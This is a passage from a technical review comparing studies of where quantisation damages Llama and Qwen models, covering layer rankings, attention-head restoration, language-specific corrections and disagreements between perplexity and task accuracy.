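$$I = 1 - \frac{|C_{\text{in}} \cap C_{\text{out}}|}{|C_{\text{in}} \cup C_{\text{out}}|}.$$

If a layer changes the list from "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan" to "Rome", "Paris" and "Naples", the two lists share two of their four distinct tokens and the layer scores 0.5. If it only swaps "Rome" and "Paris", it scores zero, although it has changed the prediction. The Llama models in the study use a separate matrix for the unembedding, so the lists differ from those the logit lens would give.

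Zeng and colleagues scored layers by how much they changed the top tokens, then gave the higher-scoring layers 8 bits and the others 4. In three Llama models, their ranking beat one based on the cosine between a layer's input and output in about 75% of comparisons on question-answering tasks and 90% on perplexity. A change in the top tokens is a somewhat better guide to which layers should get 8 bits than a change in the vector's direction. The comparison doesn't show how closely either ranking matches the damage from rounding each layer.

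### Damage spread over many heads

Rounding can also damage a computation in many places at once, so that repairing any one of them hardly helps. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found this in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* when they rounded activations to 4 bits. In their retrieval task, the model reads 16 pairs of random tokens and must recall the partner of one token. They restored the outputs of selected attention heads to their original values and measured how much of the correct answer's lost log-probability returned.

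| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 1,152 | 672 | 448 |
| Loss recovered by restoring the top 30 | 71% | 74% | 59% |
| Top 12 heads that help retrieval on their own | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Top 12 heads that help copying on their own | 7 | 10 | 11 |

The last row is for a different task, in which the model must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Single heads matter in that task. For retrieval, Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that the damage is collective, but this may mean only that each head's share is small. If 30 heads contributed equally to a recovery of 71%, each would account for about 2.4%, which a test on 500 examples could easily miss.

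Thirty heads are still a small fraction of the heads in these models, so the damage to retrieval is concentrated in relatively few of them. But the ranking doesn't separately show where the models compute, because it multiplies each head's rounding error by a gradient. The heads are also spread across many blocks, so no single block may stand out.

A successful intervention on these heads can be misleading too. Sathyanarayanan and Xu amplified the outputs of the 30 heads that attended most strongly to the answer in the original Qwen3-4B. This raised the rounded model's accuracy from 42% to 54%, above the original model's 52%. But the same amplification raised the original model's accuracy to 61%, so it improved retrieval in general and left much of the gap caused by rounding. Keeping a few of the most affected heads at 8 bits recovered part of the loss on retrieval, but made no clear difference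 to ordinary question answering.

### Perplexity and accuracy can point to different places

Where the damage appears can also depend on how it is measured. In Qwen3-4B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding only the inputs to the down matrices raised perplexity from 6.75 to 9.32, while rounding every input raised it to 10.11. Rotating the down-matrix inputs more thoroughly before rounding removed the increase they caused. But retrieval accuracy stayed at about 43%, compared with 52% in the original model, because the loss of accuracy was spread over several kinds of input.

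*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) reports a similar split across depth. Thomas rounded Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits using English calibration text, which damaged other languages much more than English. To repair the damage, Thomas added a small trained correction to each matrix, with a separate set for each language. In Llama, correcting only the lower half of the layers recovered about 10 points more of the perplexity loss than correcting all of them. But on exam questions, correcting the lower half recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 17% for all layers.

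Thomas attributes this to where the errors are largest. In Llama, they are largest in layers 7 to 14 of 28, and many later layers depend on these. In Qwen, they are largest in layers 18 to 30 of 36. On this account, a correction can restore the final probabilities without repairing the intermediate steps needed to answer exam questions.

The evidence for a split in Llama is weaker than it looks. The 17% is an average over eight languages, but Thomas trained the half-model corrections for only four. Those four include Chinese and Korean, where correcting all layers improved accuracy least. The perplexity results also vary a lot. Correcting all of Llama's layers recovered 76% of the loss for Chinese in one comparison and 22% in another with the same settings.

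The best place to repair wasn't where local errors were large, either. Correcting only layers 7–14 recovered 37% of the perplexity loss, while correcting throughout the model recovered 45%. In the same Llama model, Hu and Ramachandran recovered the most by restoring block 1, although they used a different rounding method and number of bits.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in what they mapped, what they repaired and what they counted as damage:

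| | Map of the computation | Test of the damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Ramachandran | Head activity, activation patching | Restoring blocks, 22 tasks | Mostly disagree |
| Chang and colleagues | Logit lens | Restoring late weights, web text | Disagree |
| Probe experiment | Linear probes | Rounding layers, linguistic tasks | Agree, partly by construction |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gradient × size of each weight | Protecting weights, one task | Agree |
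| LeVi and colleagues | Variety and variance of vectors | Choosing bits for layers, one task | Unclear |
| Zeng and colleagues | Change in top tokens | Choosing bits for layers, several tasks | Better than a cosine ranking |

None of these studies compared sensitivity with direct logit attribution, so they don't test whether the blocks that directly add the most to the answer's logit are also the most sensitive to rounding.

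The breadth of the tasks explains part of the disagreement. Suppose four tasks each depend on a different block. Restoring one block repairs one task completely but recovers only a quarter of the average loss, so the damage looks diffuse even though each task's damage is in a single block. Hu and Ramachandran averaged over 22 tasks, while the probe experiment looked at one linguistic property at a time. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because restoring three blocks recovered the average loss in Qwen3-8B, and the damage to a very narrow retrieval task was spread over dozens of heads.

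The size of the unit also matters. The blocks of Llama-3-8B together contain about 7 billion weights, so the 0.35% that Xiao and colleagues protected is roughly 24 million, or a ninth of one block. If the important weights are scattered through the model, a few of them can account for much of the damage even if no single block does. Hu and Ramachandran recognise this and limit their conclusion to whole layers.

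Rounding a block and restoring it also measure different things. If a prediction needs two blocks to be accurate, rounding either one ruins it, but restoring one while the other stays rounded recovers nothing. Compensation has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example with blocks A, B and C. In Qwen3-8B, Hu and Ramachandran attribute at most 13% of the damage to any single block, yet restoring the best one recovered 40%. Activation patching in an otherwise intact model is closer to rounding one block than to restoring one, and this alone may make it a poor predictor of what restoring a block recovers.

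Finally, perplexity and task scores respond to different kinds of damage. In the 3-bit perplexity map of Wang, Xue and colleagues, block 31, the last block of Llama-3-8B, was by far the most sensitive. Hu and Ramachandran restored blocks 0 and 31 in a 4-bit version of the model and recovered only 2% of the lost task score. The studies' different bit widths and designs may explain some of this discrepancy. But damage to the last block can also make a model's probabilities much too flat or too sharp without changing which answer ranks first, which raises perplexity a lot but doesn't affect a multiple-choice score.
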